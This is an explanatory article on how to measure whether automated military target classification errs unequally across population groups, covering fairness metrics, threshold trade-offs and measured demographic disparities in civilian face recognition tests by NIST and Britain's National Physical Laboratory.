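# Measuring whether automated target classification errs unequally across populations

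## What automated target classification is and how it can be wrong

Automated target classification is the use of software to sort people and objects into targets and non-targets, based on data from military sensors such as cameras, radar and heat detectors, or from other sources such as phone records. Armed forces build this software into weapons that strike without further orders and into programs that suggest targets to officers. Like any classifier, it makes mistakes, and software that distinguishes fighters from farmers fairly well in one region or ethnic group may do so badly in another. Researchers have measured differences of this kind in civilian face recognition and pedestrian detection. Since about 2017, diplomats, lawyers and engineers have examined whether military systems have them too, how anyone could find out, and how the law applies to them, but they have had very little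 data to work with.

### From sensor to decision

When a drone films a village road, its software first detects people and vehicles by searching each frame for regions that look like them. It then classifies what it has found, for instance as a person with a rifle or a person with a spade. Some systems also identify people by comparing a face, a voice or a phone with stored records to find a name. Each step produces a score, rather than a yes or no, for how closely the input resembles what the software learned from its training examples, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a match or a target.

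Suppose the software gives a man on the road a score of 0.82 for "armed". At a threshold of 0.8 he is a possible target, and at 0.9 he is not. A higher threshold spares civilians whom the software has scored too high, but it also misses more real fighters. For software that counts civilians near a planned strike, a lower threshold is more cautious because it finds more of them, though it also produces some false alarms. The score is also easy to misread. *Algorithmic Bias and the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2018 primer from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), gives the example of a monitoring system that treats a measure of uncertainty about someone's identity as the probability that the person is a terrorist.

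A target profile is the set of sensor-readable features that a weapon's software treats as marking a person or object as a target. Article 36, a British campaign organisation, gave an early treatment of the idea in its discussion paper *Target profiles* (2019). *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes how a weapon might recognise a type of military vehicle by its outline, its movement and its heat or radar signature. For a warship or a missile, such a profile can come close to describing the object itself. A fighter without a uniform has no such signature, so the profile has to rely on proxies, features that stand in for fighter status, such as carrying a weapon in a group or using a prepaid phone.

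According to the ICRC, a system's performance depends on whether the profile fits the legal definition of a military objective, how accurately the sensor reads the scene, how reliably the software matches the reading to the profile, and how accurately the strike lands. Engineers can test the last three on a range. Those tests do not establish whether the profile fits the legal definition, because a system can match its profile perfectly and still kill a civilian if the profile also describes civilians. A high accuracy figure for spotting "armed men in groups" therefore does not measure how many armed men in groups are fighters.

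The consequences of a classification error depend on whether the software is part of an autonomous weapon system or a decision support system. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human action. It need not contain any AI, and the ICRC counts landmines as an unsophisticated example. A decision support system proposes or ranks targets, or estimates how many civilians are present, for a human who decides. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) distinguishes the two by how a mistake leads to harm. A false identification by an autonomous weapon can lead directly to a lethal strike, while one by a decision support system harms someone only if a person acts on it.

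That human step is a real difference between decision support and autonomous weapons, but its size is uncertain. Autonomous weapons operate when a force carries out an attack, while decision support can shape the earlier work of drawing up target lists, so a wrong classification may be on the list long before anyone considers the strike. Blanchard and Bruun also warn that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can turn the human into a passive approver, which would leave little practical difference between the two kinds of system.

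### Two errors that harm civilians

These errors matter because the principle of distinction requires parties to an armed conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives. They may direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities.

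*Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in August 2025, describes misidentification as one of two ways civilians can be harmed. In misidentification, the software classes a civilian as a target. For example, if the training data showed the enemy as groups of young men with weapons, the software may class men out hunting as fighters.

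The other route is failure to identify, where the software does not detect a civilian who is present and the commander's estimate of the harm an attack will do leaves that person out. For example, software whose training images contained nobody in a wheelchair may fail to detect a wheelchair user in the courtyard next to a weapons store. The attack is aimed at the store and not at that person, but the commander plans it using a civilian count that is too low and may choose a larger bomb as a result.

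A single accuracy figure does not show how false targets and missed civilians interact. If the same software both looks for targets and counts bystanders, it cannot misclassify a person it never detects as a target. A group that the software detects poorly could therefore have a low false-target rate (the share of its civilians wrongly classed as targets) but a high missed-civilian rate (the share of its civilians present whom the software fails to detect). Someone who checked only the false-target rate would conclude that the software treated this group well.

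Software can also overlook fighters. If it was trained only on images of male combatants, it might overlook women who fight. SIPRI leaves this mistake aside as an operational problem without humanitarian risk, which is reasonable for a report on the law of war. But overlooking fighters can put civilians at risk. A force that keeps missing fighters in one district has a reason to lower the threshold there, and more of that district's civilians will then score above it.

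### What "bias" means here

Writers on the subject use "bias" in at least two senses. The 2018 UNIDIR primer uses it neutrally, for any "deviation from a standard", and notes that one algorithm can deviate from a statistical standard while meeting a moral or legal one, or the reverse. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024), an earlier SIPRI paper, illustrates the neutral sense with a self-driving car that drives better in London because its training data came from there. It contrasts this with a value-laden sense, in which bias is unfair treatment of a group and therefore bad by definition. Delegates in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have argued over whether bias is wanted or unwanted, apparently meaning different things by the word.

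SIPRI's 2025 report uses "bias" in the value-laden sense. It defines a military AI system as biased when the system is "unintentionally inclined towards or against certain individuals or groups of people" and the inclination is both systemic and unfair. "Systemic" excludes chance mistakes, so the harm has to come from something structural, such as training data that leave out a minority.

In the neutral sense of the word, a weapon programmed to attack one type of enemy tank is biased towards that tank. SIPRI uses this example and calls the bias desirable and justified. It falls outside the definition on every count, because the designers intended it, it concerns a class of military equipment rather than a group of people, and it follows the distinction between military and civilian that the law requires armies to draw. The preference for the tank is about what the weapon selects when it works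 correctly, whereas unequal error is about how often it goes wrong, and for whom. The same weapon could have both if it also mistook one farming region's tractors for tanks more often than another's.

Proxies fit the definition less well. A programmer who makes "young man with a weapon" part of a target profile does so on purpose, but presumably does not intend the profile to catch hunters in one community more often than shopkeepers in another. SIPRI treats such cases as bias, which makes sense only if "unintentionally" refers to the unequal result and not to the choice of feature. The word "unfair" raises a separate difficulty. A test can measure a group gap, meaning a difference or ratio between two groups' rates of the same error, but it cannot establish that the gap is unfair, which takes a further argument about reasons and alternatives.

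### How the worry entered the debate

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than a decade, but the concern about unequal error came from research on civilian software. UNIDIR's 2018 primer grew out of a meeting on bias that UNIDIR held in New York in October 2017. The primer drew on known failures in areas such as lending, teacher evaluation and law enforcement, and acknowledged that little had yet been published about bias in weapons. Its argument about training data is still sound. Developers usually work far from the theatre of operations and may have no access to the people and terrain the system will meet. The system then works properly in the narrow setting where they built it, and its faults appear only in wider use. Since most developers keep their training data secret, users may not learn of the problem until there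 has been "a substantial accumulation of harms".

Chandler (2021), in *Does Military AI Have Gender?*, a later UNIDIR study, reported that civilian voice recognition, image detection and machine translation all recognise men at higher rates than women. Targeting systems might also make more errors with women, but Chandler suggested that the norms of war might instead make algorithms less likely to recognise civilian men as non-combatants. This suggestion rests on scholarship about violence against men in wartime, not on a test of any software. If it is right, targeting systems could most often misclassify the people for whom civilian systems work best, and one could not infer the direction of a military gap from a civilian one.

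The subject made slow progress in Geneva. The Global Observatory's *AI is Often Biased* (2021) describes a dispute that September over whether a draft text should mention "social biases, including gender and racial bias". According to a UNIDIR factsheet (2024), gender bias stayed on the agenda in 2022 and 2023 but was missing from the final documents. In March 2024, a group of states submitted a working paper on bias alone, *Addressing Bias in Autonomous Weapons*. Reaching Critical Will's archive page, *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2024), lists six sponsors: Canada, Costa Rica, Germany, Ireland, Mexico and Panama. Blanchard and Bruun list nine, adding Austria, Belgium and Uruguay, which probably joined after the paper first circulated. The sponsors pointed to growing documentation of gender and racial bias in AI.

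In *Falling under the radar*, Bode (2024) called that session the expert group's most substantive discussion of bias to date. Bode also gave the fullest defence of borrowing from civilian research, arguing that armed forces increasingly work with civilian technology companies and that military and civilian systems use the same techniques, such as machine learning. Both points are good reasons to expect unequal error in military systems, but neither can be used to estimate its size.

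SIPRI's 2025 report then moved from describing bias to examining which rules it might break. Its main source was a workshop in Stockholm in February 2025, where 15 experts worked through invented cases, including a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target) trained to hold fire when a person raised both arms. The examples of the hunters and the wheelchair user are likewise plausible accounts of how a system could fail, not reports of real incidents.

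### What is public in late 2026

According to the ICRC, armed forces currently tend to use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present and almost always with an operator who can intervene. If so, software that classifies people would mainly be used in decision support systems, which Israel has reportedly used in Gaza and Russia and Ukraine have reportedly used in their war.

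The boundary also looks least secure in Ukraine. Kakissis (2026), in *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield*, described a Ukrainian company that made its money from pet cameras and now fits attack drones with AI image recognition. Toggweiler reported on the Swiss news site watson that a Ukrainian unit had killed Russian soldiers with autonomous drones, in what the report called a test two years earlier. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reported in June that the company Enabled Intelligence plans to train targeting models for drone swarms on 500,000 hours of footage from the war. Bode had warned two years before that military training data may represent one conflict and one type of operation. A model trained on footage from Ukrainian front lines may learn little about how civilians dress, move or carry tools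 anywhere else.

No armed force appears to have published a false-target rate or a missed-civilian rate, broken down by population group, for any system in service. The closest evidence on outcomes concerns Project Maven, the US programme that brought AI into the analysis of drone footage. In *Maven's dawn*, a study for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined the programme's early use in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. The version in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, also found no evidence of more accurate targeting. These findings count against the claim that such software protects civilians, but they don't provide an error rate. Deaths may rise because a force strikes more often or under looser rules, and calculating an error rate also requires the number of civilians the software examined and correctly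 did not flag as targets, which probably only the force running the system has.

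## What it means for errors to be unequal

The same mistakes can look equal or unequal depending on which denominator an analyst uses to calculate the error rate. For example, a force might be watching an area with two groups. Group A has 9,000 civilians and 100 fighters, while group B has 900 civilians and 100 fighters. In both groups, the software finds 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 1% of the civilians as targets.

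| | Flagged as a target | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, civilians | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |
| Group A, fighters | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Group B, civilians | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| Group B, fighters | 90 | 10 | 100 |

### Rates, precision and calibration

The software wrongly flags 90 of 9,000 civilians in group A and 9 of 900 in group B, so the false-target rate is 1% in both. Precision, the share of flagged people who are real targets, is 90 out of 180 in group A, or 50%, and 90 out of 99 in group B, or about 91%. A civilian runs the same risk of being flagged in either group, but an officer who acts on a flag will be wrong half the time in group A and one time in eleven in group B. The software distinguishes civilians from fighters equally well in both groups. Precision differs because group A has 90 civilians for every fighter and group B has nine, so the same 1% rate produces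 ten times as many false flags in group A alongside the same number of true ones.

The missed-civilian rate needs a separate table because it applies to software that detects people rather than targets. Suppose a district has 400 civilians on foot and 20 in wheelchairs, and the software detects 380 of those on foot and 12 of those in wheelchairs. It has missed 5% of the first group and 40% of the second, a difference that the combined rate of under 7% (28 of 420) does not show. The missed-civilian rate is a false-negative rate in the statistical sense, but for software that detects targets, the false-negative rate is the share of fighters it misses. A low false-negative rate on a data sheet is therefore reassuring about civilians only if the software was meant to detect civilians.

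Calibration is a property of the score itself, before anyone sets a threshold. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls a score well calibrated if people with the same score are equally likely to have the predicted trait, whichever group they belong to. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, also require the score to match the actual proportion, so that in each group 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 are fighters. Without that requirement, a score that gave the lowest values to the most likely fighters could still count as well calibrated, as *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out.

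A calibrated score can still give unequal precision. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the software flags 100 people in each of two groups. In one group, 80 of them scored 0.6 and 20 scored 0.9, so about 66 are fighters. In the other, 20 scored 0.6 and 80 scored 0.9, so about 84 are fighters. The scores are calibrated in both groups, but a "target" label shown without the score is correct less often in the first.

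### Differences and ratios

Whether a gap between groups is stated as a difference or a ratio matters most when errors are rare. Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, tested a summary measure of each kind on the error rates of 126 algorithms. In their sample data, false non-match rates (failures to recognise the same person) ran from 1.29% to 6.54% across demographic groups, while false match rates (taking two people for one) ran from 0.001% to about 0.05%. The false match gap is fiftyfold as a ratio but less than 0.05 percentage points as a difference. It therefore had almost no effect on the difference-based measure, and typically counted as much as the false non-match gap only if the evaluator gave it at least 99% of the weight.

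Ratios have other faults. They have no upper limit, and they are undefined when the better-off group has no errors. They also depend on whether the analyst counts failures or successes. In the wheelchair example, the software misses wheelchair users eight times as often as people on foot, yet it detects people on foot only 1.6 times as often as wheelchair users.

Whether the difference or the ratio between two groups' false-target rates is misleading depends on how many people the software scans. If it scans a million civilians in each group, rates of 0.001% and 0.05% mean 10 and 500 wrongly flagged people, so the difference in rates looks tiny but means 490 more people flagged in one group. If the rates are one and four in a million and each group has only 50,000 members, the fourfold ratio looks large but will probably never mean even one extra victim. If a force publishes each group's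 rate and the number of people scanned, readers can work out both the difference and the ratio.

### Why the measures conflict

The conflict between equal error rates and equal precision became widely known through COMPAS, a program that scores the risk that a defendant in a US court will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica examined its scores in Broward County, Florida, and found that among defendants whom police did not arrest again, the program had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. The program's developer replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Precision calculated from the published counts supports the developer's claim, at roughly 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants.

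Chouldechova showed that both sides could be right, using an identity that holds for any yes-or-no classifier. In the terms of targeting, with *p* for prevalence, the share of a group who are fighters, it reads:

false-target rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × share of fighters found

The first factor is fighters per civilian, the second is false flags per true flag, and the third is true flags per fighter. Multiplying them cancels the fighters and true flags, leaving false flags per civilian. The result is 1/90 × 1 × 0.9 = 1% for group A and 1/9 × 1/10 × 0.9 = 1% for group B.

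The identity is a matter of arithmetic, so better engineering cannot change it. Suppose the force requires a flag in group A to be as reliable as one in group B, while the software still finds 90% of the fighters. The false-target rate in group A must then fall to 0.1%, which leaves a civilian in group B ten times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in group A. If the rate in group A stays at 1%, precision there cannot exceed 53% even if the software finds every fighter.

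Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores, without any threshold. They set three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score for civilians in both groups, and the same average score for fighters in both groups. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or both groups have the same prevalence. In a calibrated system, a group's average score equals its prevalence, *p*. If civilians average *x* and fighters average *y*, then *p* = (1 − *p*)*x* + *py*, which rearranges to *p*/(1 − *p*) = *x*/(1 − *y*). If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, *p* must be too, unless every civilian scores 0 and every fighter scores 1. The proof also applies to scores that officers assign by judgement.

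Neither result shows which measure is right, and Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend one. The results also don't rule out near-equality. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, found many possible classifiers that were nearly equal on precision and both error rates at once, even with moderate differences in prevalence. They suggest that gaps of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points may be acceptable, depending on the use. Such gaps may suit loans or school tutoring, but in targeting, a false-target rate five points higher in group A would mean 540 wrongly flagged civilians instead of 90.

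The theorems also don't explain any particular gap. If prevalence differs, some gap is unavoidable, but poor training can make it far larger. A force that attributes a gap to differing prevalence should therefore show that the gap is no larger than that difference requires.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify a system as fair. If two groups' data differ at all, a system that passes every test on the list will fail some other test, even when prevalence is equal. The failed test might concern something trivial, so the theorem is a reason to choose measures for the harm they track rather than to give up measuring.

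### Which measure fits a lethal decision

One reason to compare false-target rates is that civilians have no control over how many of their neighbours are fighters. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) favours equal error rates where a particular error is especially damaging, as in decisions about release before trial. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes the same view of detention, where a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended. The false-target rate is also easier to estimate than precision, because a tester can use recordings of known civilians. Precision also depends on how many fighters are in the area, which varies by district and which the force may not know.

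Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that equal false-positive rates have nothing to do with fairness. Long imagines a caving trip that is dangerous for anyone over six feet tall, where stride length is the only clue to height. Men and women with the same stride are equally likely to be too tall, and the organisers apply one cutoff to everyone. Since more men are tall, the cutoff might wrongly exclude 40 of 80 shorter men but only 20 of 100 shorter women. To equalise those rates, the organisers would have to turn away some women while admitting men who were just as likely to be too tall. For Long, a procedure is fair when its threshold properly weighs the interests of the people at risk, and that requires a calibrated score.

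This is a good argument against treating every gap as proof of unfairness. It is a weaker argument against measuring gaps in targeting, because it relies on calibration that a force would struggle to check. Courts can find out whether police rearrested a defendant, although, as Long acknowledges, rearrest is not the same as reoffending. A force may never learn who it struck, or whether the people it spared were fighters. Its estimate of prevalence may also come from the same intelligence that shaped the target profile.

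Precision matters most when an officer is deciding about one flagged person and needs to know how likely that person is to be a fighter. A flag in group A is much weaker evidence of this than a flag in group B. A minimum precision for every group is a better goal than equal precision, which a force could reach by making flags in group B less reliable. Where a decision support system shows the officer the score, calibration serves the same purpose, because the officer can then apply one standard to everyone.

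The missed-civilian rate is the natural choice for software that counts bystanders, because the commander's estimate of harm leaves out each person the software misses. On balance, the false-target rate and the missed-civilian rate are the best measures for comparing groups, because both describe risks to people the law protects. They should be used with a minimum precision requirement, because a 1% false-target rate sounds safe even though half the flags in group A are wrong at that rate.

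### What thresholds can and cannot fix

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* derives a decision threshold from the costs and benefits of each outcome, which must be chosen beforehand. In its bail example, if preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detaining someone, a judge should detain defendants with at least a 50% chance of committing one. By the same arithmetic, a force that considered killing a civilian nine times as bad as sparing a fighter, and weighed nothing else, would require at least a 90% probability that the target is a fighter. With accurate scores, that threshold would also guarantee at least 90% precision in every group.

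Using the same threshold for both groups produces unequal error rates when one group's civilians tend to score higher. Suppose more of group B's civilians carry long tools, and at a threshold of 0.8 the software wrongly flags 1% of group A's civilians (90 people) and 3% of group B's (27 people). Raising group B's threshold to 0.9 might lower its rate to 1% (nine people), but the software would then find perhaps 75 of that group's fighters instead of 90.

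Whether separate thresholds treat people unequally depends on why the scores differ. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* reports that women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. The score overstated women's risk, so a higher threshold for women would have corrected the error. If group B's civilians score too high because the software misclassifies spades as rifles, a higher threshold for group B would likewise correct the error. Long's objection applies only where the scores are already accurate. In either case, the system must identify a person's group before choosing the threshold, and it may identify the wrong one.

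Raising a match threshold for everyone can reduce bias, but it also reduces the number of matches. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, British police chiefs raised the threshold of a national face search tool to a level that greatly reduced its bias. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. The chiefs reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained about losing leads. A military unit short of targets would presumably feel similar pressure to lower its threshold.

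A system can also equalize error rates by making one group worse off, or even by flagging everyone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a case in which a lower threshold for one group raises its false-positive rate to 26.9%, level with the other group's. The gap closes because the system wrongly flags more people in the better-treated group, although it also misses fewer true cases there. In the spade example, the force could lower group A's threshold until the software wrongly flagged 3% of its civilians too. That would put another 180 people in danger without making any of the 27 in group B safer.

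Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this "levelling down". They object to it when one group's loss does not help the other, and they note that many standard fairness methods produce such losses. They propose minimum acceptable rates for every group instead. For a target classifier, that would mean capping the false-target rate for every group, so the only way to comply is to reduce errors where they are highest. This section does not address how a more accurate but unequal system compares morally and legally with a less accurate but equal one, which is a separate question.

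### Exposure

A false-target rate usually describes one look at one person, but people live under surveillance for weeks. Suppose two villages each have 900 civilians and the same 1% rate, and a drone scans one village weekly and the other daily. The first will get about nine false flags a week and the second 63. If each scan were an independent draw, a civilian would have about a 4% chance of at least one false flag in four weekly scans and a 26% chance in thirty daily scans. Real errors tend to repeat, because a farmer who looks armed on Monday will probably look armed on Tuesday, so the extra flags would fall more heavily on the same people.

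More observation can also raise the error rate itself. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) models a system that checks 100 attributes of each person, such as places visited, and flags anyone who matches three or more suspicious patterns. In its example, two neighbourhoods have 100,000 innocent residents each. Each attribute has a 0.5% chance of matching by accident in the less watched neighbourhood and a 2% chance in the more watched one. This fourfold difference produces 23 times as many false alerts in the more watched neighbourhood, about 32,300 compared with 1,400.

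Pollanen concludes that adjusting thresholds cannot remove this disparity, which is true if both neighbourhoods share the same threshold. If the system required six matches instead of three, the same model would give one or two false alerts in the less watched neighbourhood and about 1,660 in the other. The difference would be much smaller, but the ratio would rise above 1,000. Raising the threshold to six only in the more watched neighbourhood would bring its rate to about 1.7%, close to the other's 1.4%, but the system would then miss more of the real suspects there.

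The makeup of a watchlist can also expose groups to unequal risk. Rathgeb, Drozdowski and colleagues (2021) explain in *Demographic Fairness in Biometric Systems* that false matches are much more likely between people of the same demographic group, so a group that makes up more of a watchlist will suffer more of them. A force whose list of suspects comes mainly from one community would therefore misidentify that community's civilians more often, even if its algorithm compared every pair of faces equally well. A civilian's risk over a month depends on the error rate, the number of scans and the contents of the list, but a laboratory test usually measures only the error rate.

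### Which groups to compare

Diplomatic debate has focused on gender and race. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, add disability, age, socio-economic class, language and culture. Some of their examples are groups that no census records, such as migrant workers who fit a target profile because they use prepaid phones. A useful list of groups would therefore start with the features in the profile and identify the civilians who share them, such as hunters, herders or people whose loose clothing could hide a weapon.

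Such traits overlap with the categories that discrimination law recognises. Rathgeb and colleagues give the example of a beard, which may be a personal style or a religious practice common in one community. A test that compared only religions might find a gap but not explain it, while a test that compared only bearded and clean-shaven men might not show who is harmed. Tests also need to divide buildings into groups. Blanchard and Bruun describe a system that learns what protected buildings look like from Western architecture, such as churches, and then applies that pattern everywhere.

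The comparison may also be between armed parties. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) measures how often language models label violence against civilians as a battle, and compares the rate between the armed actors responsible. If a model mislabeled one side's attacks this way more often, any conflict record compiled with it would be distorted. If a force later used that record as ground truth (the correct answers against which it scores a targeting system), the system's measured error rates would be distorted too.

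Comparing error rates by a single trait, such as race, can conceal large gaps within a group. Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) tested the face search software in the police national database. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the false-positive rate at a lower setting was 0.04% for white subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. Among Black subjects, it was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women.

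Differences in error rates can cancel out completely when traits are compared one at a time. Suppose software wrongly flags 2% of young herders and 2% of older townspeople, but no older herders or young townspeople. If the four groups are the same size, the rate is 1% for the young, the old, the herders and the townspeople, so comparing by age alone or by herders against townspeople shows no difference. Testing every combination becomes impractical as traits are added. Two sexes, four age bands, five ethnic groups, three styles of dress and the use or non-use of a wheelchair make 240 combinations, many with too few test cases to reveal a difference.

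Someone has to choose how to divide people into groups, and that choice can hide unequal errors. Howard and colleagues show this with three groups that suffer 5, 5 and 10 errors. Merging the first two gives two groups with 10 errors each, and a standard measure of inequality drops from 0.25 to zero. They recommend that evaluators report how they defined the groups and how large each one was. For a weapon, fixing the groups before the test would be safer still, because nobody could redraw them after seeing the results.

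## Measured differences in face recognition and person detection

Researchers have compared groups on four tasks that are easy to confuse. One-to-one matching decides whether two photographs show the same person, as at an automated passport gate. One-to-many search compares one face with everyone on a list and returns the closest faces. Face analysis gives a face a label, such as "female" or "about 34", without identifying anyone. Person detection finds people in a picture, whether or not their faces are visible, and its miss rate is the closest non-military equivalent of a military system's missed-civilian rate. Error rates for a group can be high on one task and low on another, so each task needs its own figures.

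### Guessing sex and age from a face

In *Gender Shades* (2018), the study that made the subject famous, Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face as male or female, which is a different task from face recognition. Existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so they collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and sorted the faces into lighter and darker skin using a six-point scale from dermatology.

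The programs labelled sex correctly for 88% to 94% of all the faces, but the error rate for darker-skinned women was 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.5% for Face++ and 34.7% for IBM. No program mislabelled more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. People often cite these figures in arguments about police face recognition, but the figures don't apply there, because mislabelling a woman as a man is a different error from mistaking her for another person, and a matching program need not estimate sex at all.

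The gap shrank quickly once the companies knew about it. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test on the same photographs and found error rates for darker-skinned women of 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had rates of 31.4% and 22.5%. This difference suggests that public testing pushed the first three companies to improve, although some of the gain may have come from tuning their products to this kind of portrait.

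In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested six facial age estimators on about 11.5 million photographs. The lowest average error on visa photographs was 3.1 years, down from 4.3 years in 2014, but errors were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's.

### Matching two photographs

NIST's main study of face recognition across demographic groups is its 2019 report, IR 8280. It covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers and used 18 million images of 8 million people, according to the Security Industry Association (2020), a trade body. The images came from US police mugshots, visa photographs, applications for immigration benefits and border crossings. NIST grouped the people by sex, age, and race or country of birth.

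NIST found that most of the algorithms had error rates that differed between groups, and that the differences were much larger for false matches than for false non-matches. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of ten to more than a hundred. In the good-quality application photographs, they were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people born in Eastern Europe. In the mugshots, they were highest for American Indians and also raised for African American and Asian people. Women had more false matches than men, and children and old people had more than middle-aged adults.

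False non-match rates usually differed by less than a factor of three, and the ranking of the groups depended on the photographs. In the mugshots, Asian and American Indian people had the highest rates, while Black and white people had the lowest. In the lower-quality border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean had the highest rates. In the mugshot data, software was more likely to confuse two Black people than two white people, but it was no worse at matching two photographs of the same Black person, so the statement that face recognition "works worse" for Black people is incomplete.

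The industry read the report differently. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* pointed out that false non-match rates were generally below 1%, with many below 0.5%. NIST had found smaller gaps between groups in that error than in false positives. The association also named six suppliers of search algorithms with no detectable group difference in false positives. This point is more important, because it means large gaps were not inevitable even in 2019.

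NIST now tests face recognition algorithms continuously. Its results page, *FRTE Demographics*, compares false match rates in 50 groups defined by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. Each comparison pairs two different people of the same sex, age band and region, which is a harder test than pairing a young man with an old woman. NIST sets one threshold for each algorithm so that 3 in 100,000 comparisons overall produce a false match, then reports how far each group's rate departs from that. To measure false non-matches, it compares medium-quality photographs from airport immigration desks with good portraits, and groups people only by region of birth.

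The page summarizes the gap in several ways, including the ratio of the worst group's rate to the best group's and the ratio of the worst rate to the average. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* compares results on this test for 2018 and 2024 versions of the German company Cognitec's software. It reports clear improvement for West African women aged 65 and over, the group with the most false matches.

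Overall accuracy has also become very high. According to Policing Insight, the top 16 algorithms in NIST's ranking all miss fewer than 1% of true matches when NIST holds false positives at 0.3%. However, these figures are not broken down by group.

### Searching a list of faces

A small gap in one-to-one false match rates can become a large one in a search, because each search involves many comparisons. Suppose software falsely matches two different people from group A in three of every million comparisons, and two different people from group B in three of every 10,000. If someone is searched against a list of 10,000 other people from their own group, and each comparison is independent, the chance of at least one false match is about 3% for group A and about 95% for group B. NIST warns that this model does not fit every product, because some search algorithms do more than run separate comparisons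 and sort the results.

In its search experiments, NIST (2019) used lists with equal numbers from two groups, such as Black and white men, to separate the algorithm's behaviour from the make-up of the list. NPL has since run similar tests on British police systems, and these are unusually informative because NPL ran several algorithms on the same people.

*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports the first test, which the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) ran for London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. In the summer of 2022, NPL gathered data from about 400 people, most from acting agencies and some of them teenage police cadets. They posed for photographs and then walked repeatedly past police cameras during five real deployments in London and Cardiff. NPL searched for them among roughly 180,000 custody photographs, with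 equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. When the photographs searched included none of the participants, any match was false.

The software was NeoFace, from the Japanese company NEC. On still photographs, it placed the right person first in every search. On live video, at the default threshold of 0.60, it recognised people on 89% of their walks past the cameras, and there were too few false matches to show a difference between groups. At 0.56, false matches were more common, and 33 people had at least one. Mansfield counted 22 Black people, eight Asian people and three white people among them, although Black people accounted for only 29% of the walks. The scores differed between groups whichever threshold was used, but the default threshold kept nearly all of that difference from producing false matches.

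The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) then tested the Cognitec software that British police forces use to search the Police National Database. Forces run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody images, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which the government made public that December, covers 3,513 searches for people who were in the test database and 3,914 for people who were not. Without a match-score threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the searches for people in the database.

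The test's best-known result is the large gap between Black women and white people at a threshold of 0.80. The false positive rate for white people at that threshold was only 0.04%, which probably reflects a single false match, so the ratio of about 140 between Black and white people is very imprecise. At 0.70, the rates were 51% for Black people and 11.6% for white people. The ratio was therefore lower, at about four, but the difference grew from five percentage points to 39. A force that lowered its threshold could report a smaller ratio while wrongly matching far more Black people.

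At a threshold of 0.90, there were no false matches, but the software missed people in some groups more often than in others. It found 98% of the Asian people in the database, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people. Black men had the lowest rate, at 83%. At 0.80, they had very few false matches, while Black women were the group most exposed to that error.

The Home Office says the system returned the right person in over 99% of searches at the setting police use, which in NPL's figures corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. It said the bias occurs "in a limited set of circumstances". The department received the draft findings in March 2024, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament, *Police* (Jones, 2026). If forces kept searching at the same pace, they ran about half a million searches between then and publication.

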